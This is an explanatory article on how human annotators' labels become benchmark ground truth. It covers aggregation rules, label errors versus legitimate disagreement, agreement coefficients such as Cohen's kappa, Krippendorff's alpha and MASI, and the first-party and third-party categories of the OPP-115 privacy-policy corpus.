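# Human labels as ground truth: disagreement, ambiguous categories and assessor error in evaluation

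## How human labels become a benchmark's ground truth

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a system's answers. For many tasks, scoring requires an answer key, which people write by reading each text or looking at each image and assigning it one or more categories from a list. Each entry in the key is a reference label, which many papers call a gold label or ground truth. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, raters or judges, and "assessor" here covers all of them. A system gains credit when its output matches the reference label and loses credit otherwise, so whatever influenced the label also affects the score.

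### From a sentence to a reference label

For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers experienced in labelling projects. They found roughly the same process across disciplines. A team designs the task, recruits assessors, collects labels and checks their quality, then either repairs the labels or settles on final ones.

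In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three assessors label the emotions in all of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, split into 1,677 segments of about a sentence each. The assessors were native English speakers in their mid-twenties, and all were research assistants of the same researcher. The guidelines told them to read the book first, then label each sentence in context with either "no emotion" or up to three of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. For the sentence '"That's very kind of you," the old man said', two assessors chose joy and trust, and the third chose sadness, surprise and trust.

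An answer key needs one entry, so the three assessors' labels have to be combined by an aggregation rule, such as majority vote. Ohman and Koufakou tried two rules. The first, a union, keeps every emotion that any assessor chose, so the Hemingway sentence is labelled joy, sadness, surprise and trust. The second records the share of assessors who chose each emotion, which gives 1 for trust, 2/3 for joy, and 1/3 each for sadness and surprise. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in *BRIGHTER*, a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages with emotion labels. They count an emotion as present only if at least two assessors chose it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, exceeds 0.5. With three assessors, any two votes are enough, since even two ratings of 1 and a 0 average 0.67. This rule would label the Hemingway sentence joy and trust, so a system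 that answers "sadness" would be right under the union and wrong under the stricter rule, even though both use the same votes.

Choices made before the voting also affect the ground truth. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had coded gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The researcher's team switched from single sentences to longer passages because it expected better agreement. As a result, a remark repeated three times in one exchange counted only once.

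### One category or several

In single-choice classification every item gets exactly one category, so a scheme of eight emotions allows eight answers. In multi-label classification an item may get none, one or several, so each category becomes a separate yes-or-no question and there are 256 possible combinations. An assessor who sees both joy and trust in the old man's reply must drop one of them in a single-choice task, and two assessors who both see joy and trust but drop different ones will appear to disagree. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that when more than one label is correct for an image or text, the tagging task would have been better framed as multi-label from the start. In BRIGHTER, about 49 per cent of the English test items carry more than one emotion, while none of the Tatar ones do.

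In multi-label schemes, an empty box is ambiguous. An assessor may have considered fear and rejected it, or may never have considered it. One of Ohman and Koufakou's assessors left about nine tenths of a novel blank, although "no emotion" was an option. This assessor's overlap with a colleague, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 when the researchers counted the blanks as rejections and 0.39 on the sentences the assessor had labelled.

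### Scoring a multi-label answer

BRIGHTER's guidelines give "I just passed my exams!" as an example of joy and "I can't believe he just proposed to me!" as an example of surprise. The hypothetical system answers below cover these two sentences and the Hemingway sentence, with only three categories kept.

| Text | Reference labels | System's output |
|---|---|---|
| "That's very kind of you," the old man said. | joy, trust | joy |
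| "I just passed my exams!" | joy | joy |
| "I can't believe he just proposed to me!" | surprise | joy, surprise |

Precision (P) is the share of the system's labels that appear in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference labels that the system found. The system assigned joy three times and was right twice, so its precision on joy is 2/3. It found both instances of joy in the reference, so its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). This equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct labels, FP labels wrongly added and FN labels missed. F1 is 0.8 for joy, 1 for surprise and 0 for trust, whose only instance the system missed.

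Several metrics can summarize these results in one number. Macro F1 averages the categories' F1 values and comes to 0.60. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before applying the formula. With three correct labels, one wrongly added and one missed, it comes to 6/8, or 0.75. Exact match counts only items whose whole set of labels is right, here one in three. Plain accuracy over the nine yes-or-no decisions is 7/9, or 0.78.

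The same set of answers therefore scores anywhere from 0.33 to 0.78, depending on the measure. Macro F1 gives a rare category the same weight as a common one, so a single missed "trust" lowers the score a lot. *Ensemble Methods for Multi-label Classification* (2013) points out that exact match penalises an almost correct answer as heavily as a completely wrong one. Accuracy per decision is too lenient, because most categories are absent from most items and a system gets credit for each absence. For one classifier in *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025), accuracy per decision was about 0.97 while exact match was about 0.31. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1", which can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

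Suppose someone decides that the marriage proposal should have been labeled with joy as well as surprise. The system's output doesn't change, but exact match doubles to 2/3, micro F1 rises to 0.89 and macro F1 rises to 0.67.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

Whether anybody should make that change depends on why the system's answer differs from the label. The system may be wrong, since nothing in the words establishes that the speaker is happy, and BRIGHTER's guidelines warn that surprise may or may not go with happiness. The label may be wrong if assessors noticed the surprise and stopped there, despite the instruction to select everything that applies, and would add joy if asked again. Both answers may also be defensible, since a person can be delighted or appalled by a proposal and the text leaves this open. The system loses the same amount from its score in all three cases.

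A label error is a label that the assessor would withdraw after looking at the item again, or that the guidelines plainly exclude. An ambiguous item is one for which the category definitions allow more than one defensible labelling. Human label variation is any difference between assessors' labels that isn't due to a mistake. Some papers use this last term more loosely. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), for instance, applies it whenever several assessors give the same item different labels.

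A single vote cannot show which of these applies, because it records a category but not the reason for it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected the reasons for labels in natural language inference, a task in which an assessor decides whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four assessors labelled 500 items, giving each item as many labels as they saw fit and explaining each label in one sentence. At least a month later, the same four reviewed all 1,933 pairs of label and explanation, anonymised and including their own, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

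One item paired a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece with the sentence "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two assessors chose neutral, since a lowest price doesn't determine the highest one. One assessor chose entailment and one chose contradiction. On the second look, both of these assessors rejected their own labels, which makes both labels errors. But two of the other three assessors accepted the contradiction label and nobody accepted the entailment label, a difference that the original tally of one vote each didn't show.

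By this test, 37.6 per cent of items in the dataset contained at least one label error. Excluding those errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so the dataset contained both mistakes and legitimate differences. These rates cannot be assumed to hold for ordinary benchmarks, because the researchers drew their items from a pool on which earlier assessors had disagreed. They also depend on who checks the labels. When the other assessors do it, the share of items with a rejected label rises to 51.6 per cent.

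### One true answer, or several readings

The older view treats a reference label as an imperfect measurement. On this view, each item has one true answer, assessors report it with some error, and more votes or better assessors bring the label closer to the true answer. Survey researchers think about their data this way. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another because their memory is imprecise.

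In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that a single reference label does not suit much of the labelling people do. It makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. It makes much less sense for whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Everything ok?" Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank also argues that if several answers are plausible, a dataset with one label per item discards information, a model trained on it learns to favour one answer, and an evaluation against it marks the other plausible answers wrong. Plank therefore asks dataset builders to release every assessor's labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

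Perspectivist researchers want to preserve the different readings through training and evaluation as well. Basile and colleagues reject the proposal to test systems only on items where assessors agree, because this may raise the scores but hides what the task is like. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* and call preserving variation an end in itself, at least in data about which answers people prefer. They accept that some settings need one decision, such as a court, which issues a single ruling and records the dissenting opinions.

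Benchmark builders often feel the same pressure. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed needed one label per item even though they believed their items were ambiguous. Much like the court, a word-sense benchmark described in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) keeps one corrected reference label for scoring and publishes each reviewer's choice and rationale alongside it.

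Not every odd label reflects a difference in perspective. Plank counts attention slips as errors and lists telling them apart from variation as an open problem. In practice, the two views differ on what should happen when labels are checked again. If there is one true answer, careful rechecking should bring disagreement close to zero. In VariErr, disagreement fell, but more than one label remained on many items.

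### Separating the sources of disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 120 works and traces disagreement to the item, the task design and the assessor. An item may be ambiguous or lack context. A task may have unclear guidelines, an awkward interface or a rating scale too fine to use consistently. Assessors differ in beliefs and background, and the same assessor may also answer inconsistently. The survey reports a finding that people did so about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Basile and colleagues treat this moment-to-moment inconsistency as a separate source of disagreement and assume that the task is well designed.

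The source of disagreement determines the remedy. Harvey and colleagues distinguish cases where the instructions give assessors too little information to settle a label from cases where the data do. Better guidelines fix only the first problem. Harvey and colleagues also cite project managers who took low agreement as proof of careless work and refused to pay large groups of assessors, which cannot help if the instructions were at fault.

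Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn the distinction into a statistical model. For assessor i, item j and occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the assessor's stable habits, and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise such as fatigue. A further function converts the total into a probability. This version assumes one shared truth. For tasks with several legitimate readings, the model replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the stable difference in how assessor i reads item j. Difficulty shows up when many assessors have trouble with the same item, and habit when one assessor differs from the rest across many items. Noise shows up when an assessor labels the same item twice and gives different answers. A different reading shows up when an assessor disagrees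 with the others and keeps the same answer later.

Chew and colleagues tried this on VariErr. With the consensus label as the standard, the odds of a mislabel were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an item counted as ambiguous when assessors accepted more than one label for it, so at least one accepted label almost had to differ from the consensus. A more informative test used each assessor's own second look as the standard. Ambiguous items then had lower odds of error (an odds ratio of 0.68), as one would expect if people who chose an unpopular reading meant it. Nearly all the variation in this test was between assessors rather than items, though some of that may only reflect how self-critical each person was.

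Chew and colleagues also examined who accepted whose labels in VariErr. If most of the variation comes from the items, a shared truth is a fair assumption. If most of it comes from the people who gave the labels and from particular pairings of giver and judge, individual readings are the better description. The researchers conclude that VariErr leans towards individual readings, but their numbers look more mixed. The variance between items was 0.94, against 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for the people who gave the labels. Only the variance in judges' strictness was larger, at 1.16, and a stricter judge does not necessarily read the sentence differently. The pairings also include assessors judging their own labels, so attachment to their own answers may explain part of the pattern. The study covered four assessors and one task, and the researchers call the method "evidence toward, not a proof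 of" human label variation.

The equation has no term for task design. Everybody who worked on VariErr followed the same instructions, so the effect of those instructions cannot appear as a difference between labels. To measure that effect, a team has to label the same items again under different guidelines.

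## Measuring how far assessors agree

Comparing two assessors, or two sets of guidelines, requires a measure of how closely their labels match. Suppose assessors A and B each read the same 100 segments of text and decide whether a category such as joy applies to each one.

| | B marks joy | B leaves joy blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks joy | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A leaves joy blank | 5 | 70 | 75 |
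| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A and B give the same answer on 90 segments, so their percentage agreement, or observed agreement, is 0.90. Some of that agreement would arise even if neither of them had read the text. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that percentages from different studies aren't comparable because chance agreement depends on the number of categories and on how evenly the items are spread across them. Two people choosing at random match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. If 95 per cent of the utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and the rest are requests for information, two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will match on 90.5 per cent of them, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

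### What each coefficient takes as chance

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all measure how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the assessors achieved. With Ao for observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance, the general form is

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

This equals 1 when the assessors always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and is negative when they agree less often than that. Ae cannot be observed directly, so it has to be calculated from a model of labelling by chance, and the coefficients use different models.

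Cohen's kappa is for two assessors. Chance agreement is calculated as if each assessor labelled at random but kept their own rate of using the category. A and B both mark joy on a quarter of the segments, so by chance they would both mark a segment with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both leave it blank with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. These sum to Ae = 0.625, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.73.

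Fleiss' kappa allows more than two assessors. Observed agreement becomes the share of assessor pairs that agree, averaged over the items. On the Hemingway sentence, where two of three assessors chose joy, one of the three pairs agrees. For the chance term, Fleiss' kappa pools all the labels and treats every assessor as drawing from this common distribution, so Ae is the sum of the squared category shares.

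In the table above, the two kappas are equal because A and B mark joy equally often. They differ when one assessor uses a category more often than the other. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, one coder labels 40 of 100 utterances as statements, the other labels 30, and the two agree on 70 utterances overall. Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and the pooled version is 0.341. Cohen's is higher because it treats the difference in rates as part of chance, while pooling counts it as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling for anyone who wants to know whether other people would produce the same labels from the guidelines. They add that the choice rarely matters much, and in one of their experiments with 18 coders it made no difference before the fourth decimal place. The names cause more trouble, because Fleiss' kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. If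 a paper reports only "kappa", readers have to guess the chance model.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two labels for the same item. De is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. If every pair of different labels has a distance of 1, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. A and B produced 200 labels, 50 of them joy, so two labels drawn without replacement differ with probability 2 × 50 × 150/(200 × 199) = 0.377. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.377 = 0.735, against 0.733 for kappa. Researchers can also calculate alpha when some labels are missing, and can choose a distance that makes some disagreements count for less than others.

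### Why a model's F1 and a human kappa don't compare

F1 can also measure agreement between two people. If A's labels serve as the reference and B's as a system's output, B has 20 correct labels, 5 wrongly added and 5 missed, which gives an F1 of 40/50 = 0.80. Swapping the roles gives the same value. The overlap between the two sets of marked segments (intersection over union), a common measure in search evaluation, is 20/30 = 0.67. The four measures give 0.90, 0.80, 0.73 and 0.67 for the same 100 pairs of decisions.

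A model's F1 for joy can't be compared directly with the human kappa of 0.73. A model with an F1 of 0.75 would appear to exceed the human level, even though the two assessors reach an F1 of 0.80 with each other. No fixed formula converts one measure to the other, because kappa takes into account the segments that both assessors left blank and F1 ignores them. If there were only 10 of these segments instead of 70, F1 would still be 0.80 but kappa would drop to 0.47. With 9,970 of them, kappa would also be 0.80.

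A formula that Artstein and Poesio derive for assessors with equal rates shows why. Let δ be the share of items that both assessors mark, and ε the share that only A marks, which is also the share that only B marks. Then

κ = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − (δ + ε))

The first term is the F1 of one assessor against the other. The second is a deduction that shrinks as the number of items that both assessors left blank grows. For joy, the deduction is 0.067, and 0.80 − 0.067 = 0.73. A model's F1 should therefore be compared with one assessor's F1 against another's, for the same category on the same items.

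### Rare categories

Now take a category that each assessor marks on only 6 of the 100 segments.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 20 | 2 |
| Only A marks it | 5 | 4 |
| Only B marks it | 5 | 4 |
| Neither marks it | 70 | 90 |
| Percentage agreement | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| F1 of one against the other | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Overlap | 0.67 | 0.20 |

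Agreement has gone up because both assessors now leave the same 90 segments unmarked. Kappa has fallen sharply because two people who each marked 6 segments at random would be expected to agree on 88.7 per cent of all segments. Of the six segments A marked, B marked only two. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives a more extreme example from a project to find mentions of genes being renamed, which made up about 200 of more than 19,000 tokens. Two assessors who picked out completely different sets of 200 would still agree that 98 per cent of the tokens were something else.

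Many papers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox", and researchers dispute whether it is a defect. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) summarise the theoretical arguments in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*. Gwet, who proposed a rival coefficient called AC1, objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the labels, as if the assessors had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa on the grounds that it is hard to measure anything reliably in a population whose members are nearly all alike.

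Recent papers show the same split. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) treats a kappa of −0.11 beside 78.6 per cent exact agreement as a textbook paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for geographic data. They agreed about 13 of 14 models on one attribute and all 14 on another, yet the reported kappa is 0.00 for both, and the paper prefers AC1. These zeros look less paradoxical when checked against the formula. With 13 matches out of 14, kappa is exactly 0 only if one rater gave every model the same score, and then the scores contain no evidence that this rater could tell the levels apart. With 14 matches, the formula gives 1, or 0/0 if both raters used a single score throughout, so the second zero is presumably a placeholder for an undefined value.

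*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) measures agreement between AI providers rather than people. Their raw agreement is 95.1 per cent, but chance alone would give 93.0 per cent, and the paper calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

Artstein and Poesio give the best defence of kappa. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, coders can agree often and be right often without that ability. If 95 per cent of items belong to one category, two coders labelling at random in that proportion will both choose it for about 90 per cent of the items, and most of those labels will be correct. A low kappa in such a case means that the labels for the rare category are unreliable, even though most of the labels overall may be correct. A benchmark that reports F1 for the rare category depends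 on those unreliable labels.

AC1 avoids the drop by using a different chance term, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes-or-no decisions in which assessors marked the category. For the rare category above, AC1 is 0.91. But AC1 is a poor test of whether people can find a rare category, because two assessors who each marked 6 segments at random would get 0.87 on average. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations. When simulated assessors marked each category at random with a probability of 80 per cent, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a coefficient with Fleiss' chance term stayed at about zero.

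Kappa is unstable for the rare category. If B had marked one more of the six segments A marked, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change for the common category raises it only from 0.73 to 0.76. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.58 to 0.89 for the common category and −0.18 to 0.76 for the rare one. The rare category's interval is especially rough because there are so few shared positives, and only more examples of the category can narrow it much.

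Splitting a dataset into groups can cause the same fall. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive information from text, computes alpha separately for passages that assessors mostly redact and for harmless ones that they mostly leave alone. Alpha is low in both groups because each is nearly uniform, which the paper regards as a structural failure of the coefficient. Artstein draws the opposite lesson from a hypothetical case in which two assessors sort 100 questions and 100 declarative sentences into information requests, offers and assertions. Agreement beyond chance is 0.70 overall, but 0.06 among the questions and 0.19 among the declaratives. The assessors can tell questions from declaratives, but there is little sign that they can recognise an offer. The right figure to use depends on which distinction the benchmark is meant to test. Pooled alpha is suitable for testing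 the distinction between sensitive and harmless text, but a benchmark about offers needs separate figures for questions and declaratives.

### Agreement on sets of labels

When an item may carry several labels, a team can compute one coefficient per category or compare whole sets of labels. Separate coefficients show which categories have low agreement. Artstein and Poesio describe a scheme for labelling what speakers do in a dialogue, in which kappa was 0.76 for answering, 0.42 for agreeing and 0.15 for committing oneself to a future action.

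Teams usually want one overall figure as well. Suppose the common and rare categories above come from the same 100 segments. The plain average of their kappas is 0.51. Averaging Ao and Ae across the categories first, then applying the formula once, gives 0.63. Moons and Vandervieren report a simulation study in which this pooled kappa was almost always closer to the true value. It can also be calculated when nobody used one of the categories, even though that category's own kappa is undefined. Moons and Vandervieren's own coefficient extends Fleiss' kappa to several categories per item, and allows for weights and for subcategories that assessors can choose only after choosing the main category.

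Menzner and Leidner compare sets of labels by Hamming distance, the share of categories on which two assessors differ. They show that pooled alpha with this distance is, apart from a small-sample correction, a weighted average of the categories' separate kappas, with weights of 2p(1 − p). In the example the weights are 0.375 for the common category and 0.113 for the rare one. The common category therefore has 77 per cent of the total weight, and a reader could not tell from the pooled figure of 0.63 that agreement on the rare category had failed.

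Hamming distance counts a shared blank as agreement, so unused categories can inflate some results. In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three assessors labelled four sentences from news articles using a list of 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody chose. Dropping those 20 lowers raw agreement from 0.91 to 0.76 and AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65. The pooled kappa stays at 0.23 because a category that nobody uses has a weight of zero. Whether shared blanks should count as agreement depends on whether the assessors considered every category. An inspector who leaves a box unticked on an aircraft checklist has still checked that item. But if people are arguing over whether a drawing shows a duck or a rabbit, their agreement that it shows no other animal should count for very little.

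Other distances ignore labels that neither assessor chose. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of different labels across both. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, refined it for annotation. MASI multiplies Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose one assessor labels a passage of a privacy policy {first party} and another labels it {first party, third party}. The sets share one of two labels and one contains the other, so the similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and the distance is 2/3. On the Hemingway sentence, {joy, trust} and {sadness, surprise, trust} have a similarity of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, whereas by Hamming distance the same two assessors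 agree on five of the eight emotions.

Papers that report MASI may have computed it differently. Artstein and Poesio multiply the two distances instead of the two similarities, which puts the privacy labels 1/6 apart rather than 2/3. The Python toolkit NLTK, whose distance code is by Loper, Bird and Lippincott (*Source code for nltk.metrics.distance*), multiplies the similarities but returns 0.665, because it rounds a factor of 2/3 to 0.67. It also divides by zero when both sets are empty, so a team whose assessors may leave an item blank has to decide how to treat two blanks.

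MASI does not correct for chance, but it can serve as the distance in alpha. The value of alpha depends heavily on which distance is used. In one experiment by Artstein and Poesio, coders marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Comparing the marked words as sets gave an alpha between 0.45 and 0.55. Comparing where each stretch began and ended in the dialogue gave an alpha of at least 0.998, because all the coders had marked text close to the referring word. Measuring the end points relative to that word gave an alpha of 0.122.

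A newer method by Marchal and colleagues estimates chance agreement by resampling the labels, and can also correct F1 for chance this way. *The distribution of discourse relations within and across turns in spontaneous conversation* (2023) applies it to labels for how one utterance relates to another. On Menzner and Leidner's four sentences, the corrected F1 is 0.37, while uncorrected MASI similarity is 0.51. Teams still can't compare a corrected F1 between humans with a model's ordinary F1. Menzner and Leidner advise teams to choose the chance model in advance, to publish the raw agreement and each category's frequency along with the coefficient, and to state whether every assessor was expected to consider every category.

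### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether the labelling procedure gives the same result when other people carry it out. They don't measure validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture. Artstein and Poesio compare assessors to witnesses, who can share a prejudice and agree on something false. Artstein calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Calling it necessary assumes that each item has one correct label, so that part of the claim doesn't hold where there is human label variation.

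Training can raise agreement without improving the labels. If assessors were told to mark joy wherever a sentence ends in an exclamation mark, kappa would be close to 1, and they would agree on the marriage proposal without thinking about the speaker. Real projects have sacrificed detail for agreement in subtler ways. After low agreement on schemes that allowed several labels per utterance, many dialogue researchers went back to single labels. One single-label scheme reached a kappa of 0.80, but coders could not mark an utterance as both a statement and an acknowledgement, although an answer to a question is often both.

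Experts who have worked together for years may also agree because they know what the project is for, rather than because the written instructions are clear. If assessors discuss cases before they label them, their agreement no longer shows whether strangers could reproduce the result. Artstein and Poesio report that in a project on the structure of texts, agreement on where units begin and end rose from 0.87 to 0.97 with experienced assessors and a lot of training. The coefficient alone doesn't show whether the assessors understood the texts better or had developed shared habits.

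Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The ten segments on which A and B differ could contain ten labelling errors or ten sentences that can reasonably be read either way, and kappa is 0.73 in both cases. Any of the causes of disagreement that Xu and Jurgens list can lower kappa by the same amount. Separating errors from defensible labels requires reviewing the labels again, as in VariErr.

Agreement coefficients also ignore patterns in the disagreements. In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, which Artstein and Poesio describe, machine-learning systems could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements followed no pattern, but could do badly with highly consistent labels if the few disagreements were systematic.

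### How high is high enough?

On the best-known scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is fair, up to 0.6 is moderate, up to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested stricter thresholds of 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Recent works still differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as acceptable, while *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) puts the threshold for sufficient agreement at 0.4 to 0.6.

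The kappa of 0.73 for joy is thus substantial, only tentative or more than sufficient, depending on whose scale one uses. Its interval of 0.58 to 0.89 spans three of Landis and Koch's bands. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality. But they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, since some useful datasets reached only 0.7. They would rather see the full table of agreements and disagreements. Passonneau also argues that how much agreement is sufficient depends on the intended use of the data.

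A threshold also loses its meaning when applied to another coefficient. For the four news sentences, Menzner and Leidner calculated that AC1 would have been at least 0.83 even if the assessors had disagreed as much as possible while using each category as often as they did. That value counts as almost perfect agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The task matters too. Wilson, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus*, warn that the usual conventions don't directly apply to their kappas, which compare labels for whole segments although nobody had asked the assessors to label whole segments.

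## First-party and third-party categories in privacy policies

The kappas that Wilson and colleagues published with a warning come from OPP-115, a corpus of 115 website privacy policies that researchers still use to test language models. Two of its ten categories depend on whether the company that runs the website (the first party) or somebody else (a third party) handles a user's information. These two categories account for more than half of the annotations. One sentence can describe both parties, so assessors have to work out who is doing what before labeling it.

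### How the law students labelled the policies

To get a varied sample, the researchers collected 1,799 websites from search results for trending Google queries in May 2015. They drew eight sites from each of 15 sectors, such as news and shopping, and kept only US companies with policies in English. A few policies covered more than one of the chosen sites (Disney's also covered ESPN), which left 115 policies.

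Privacy experts, public policy experts and legal scholars wrote the category scheme, testing it on policies and revising it several times. Ten law students who had not worked on the scheme then labelled the policies. Three students read each policy independently, taking 72 minutes on average. The annotation tool showed them one paragraph-length segment at a time, in order. For each segment, a student could record any number of "data practices", or none. To record a practice, the student chose a category, filled in its attributes (such as the type of information or the purpose) and highlighted the words that supported them. Students could set an attribute to "Unspecified" if the policy left that detail out.

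The students recorded 23,194 practices in total. Fleiss' kappa in the table measures whether the three students found a category in the same segments.

| Category | What it covers | Practices | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Party Collection/Use | how and why a service provider collects user information | 8,956 | 0.76 |
| Third Party Sharing/Collection | how third parties may receive or collect user information | 5,230 | 0.76 |
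| Other | introductions, contact details, practices with no other category | 3,551 | 0.49 |
| User Choice/Control | choices and controls open to users | 1,791 | 0.61 |
| Data Security | how the company protects information | 1,009 | 0.67 |
| International and Specific Audiences | practices for one group, such as children or Californians | 941 | 0.87 |
| User Access, Edit and Deletion | whether and how users can see, change or delete their information | 747 | 0.74 |
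| Policy Change | whether and how users will hear of changes to the policy | 550 | 0.73 |
| Data Retention | how long the company stores information | 370 | 0.55 |
| Do Not Track | whether the site honours browser signals against tracking | 90 | 0.91 |

Wilson and colleagues suspect that annotators agree most on Do Not Track and specific audiences because these passages contain obvious cues, such as the phrase "do not track". Passages about first-party and third-party practices have no comparable phrase.

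The warning about these kappas matters especially for these two categories, because one segment can contain both. Suppose a paragraph has one sentence about the site's own cookies and another about an advertiser's. If one student labels both sentences correctly and another swaps the labels, both students have still found both categories in the paragraph, so kappa counts them as agreeing. The value of 0.76 therefore doesn't rule out this kind of confusion.

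Even at the level of paragraphs, the students disagreed fairly often. At least two of the three found a first-party practice in 27 per cent of the 3,792 segments, so about 1,020 segments have the first-party label by majority vote. If each student also marked about 27 per cent, a kappa of 0.76 means that any two students disagreed on about 9.5 per cent of segments and that the three were split on about 14 per cent, or roughly 540 segments.

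### What merging did to the details

The researchers merged practices that seemed to be duplicates to produce a single set of annotations. They merged practices only if different students had recorded them in the same segment and category, and if the highlighted words overlapped enough. Each attribute of a merged practice took the majority value. If there was no majority, the attribute became "Unspecified", which happened in about a third of all mergers.

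An "Unspecified" in the merged data can therefore mean that the policy left a detail out or that the students disagreed about it. For example, one attribute of third-party practices records what the third party does. *Polisis* (2018), which describes a system for classifying policy text, lists the possible values: receiving information, seeing it, collecting it on the first party's site or app, or tracking users there. If two students record an advertiser's cookie and one chooses "collect" while the other chooses "track", the action becomes "Unspecified" in the merged data, even though both students thought the policy described one.

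The merged data included practices that only one student had recorded, because the researchers thought a skilled reader's finding was worth keeping. For their own classification experiments, however, they gave a segment a category only if at least two students had found it there.

### Who is handling the information?

The one-line definitions leave assessors to work out who acts in a sentence, whether that actor counts as the site, and whether the information then goes to somebody else. Each of these invented examples makes part of that work difficult.

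| Text | Labels that the definitions allow |
|---|---|
| "We share the e-mail addresses we collect with advertisers." | first party and third party |
| "Advertisers place cookies on our site to record which pages you view." | third party |
| "A payment company collects your card number on our behalf." | first party, third party or both |
| "You can sign in with your social media account." | first party, third party, user choice or a combination |
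| "Information Collected Automatically" (a heading) | first party, third party or Other |

The sentence about e-mail addresses describes a first-party practice and a third-party practice, so a student should record both. Without the words "we collect", it would be less clear whether to record the first-party practice. The site must have obtained the addresses somehow, but a student who records only what the sentence describes would leave the first-party category blank.

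The advertisers' cookies are easy to mislabel because the collection takes place on the first party's own site. The scheme does cover this case, since it has values for third parties that collect information or track users on the site. Such cases are common, and these two values account for 220 of the 1,183 labels for third parties' actions in the results of *Polisis*. But if the policy said "We use advertisers' cookies to record which pages you view", the site would be using the cookies, and both the first-party and third-party labels would be defensible.

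A payment company that takes card numbers for a website is a separate business, which makes it a third party in the everyday sense. But it acts for the site, and if the site's own staff took the card number, everyone would call that first-party collection. The definition of first party doesn't help much, because it uses "a service provider" to mean the website, while many policies use the same term for outside contractors. Affiliates are similarly hard to classify. If ESPN passes information to Disney and one policy covers both, an assessor could see this as sharing between two companies or as the internal business of one.

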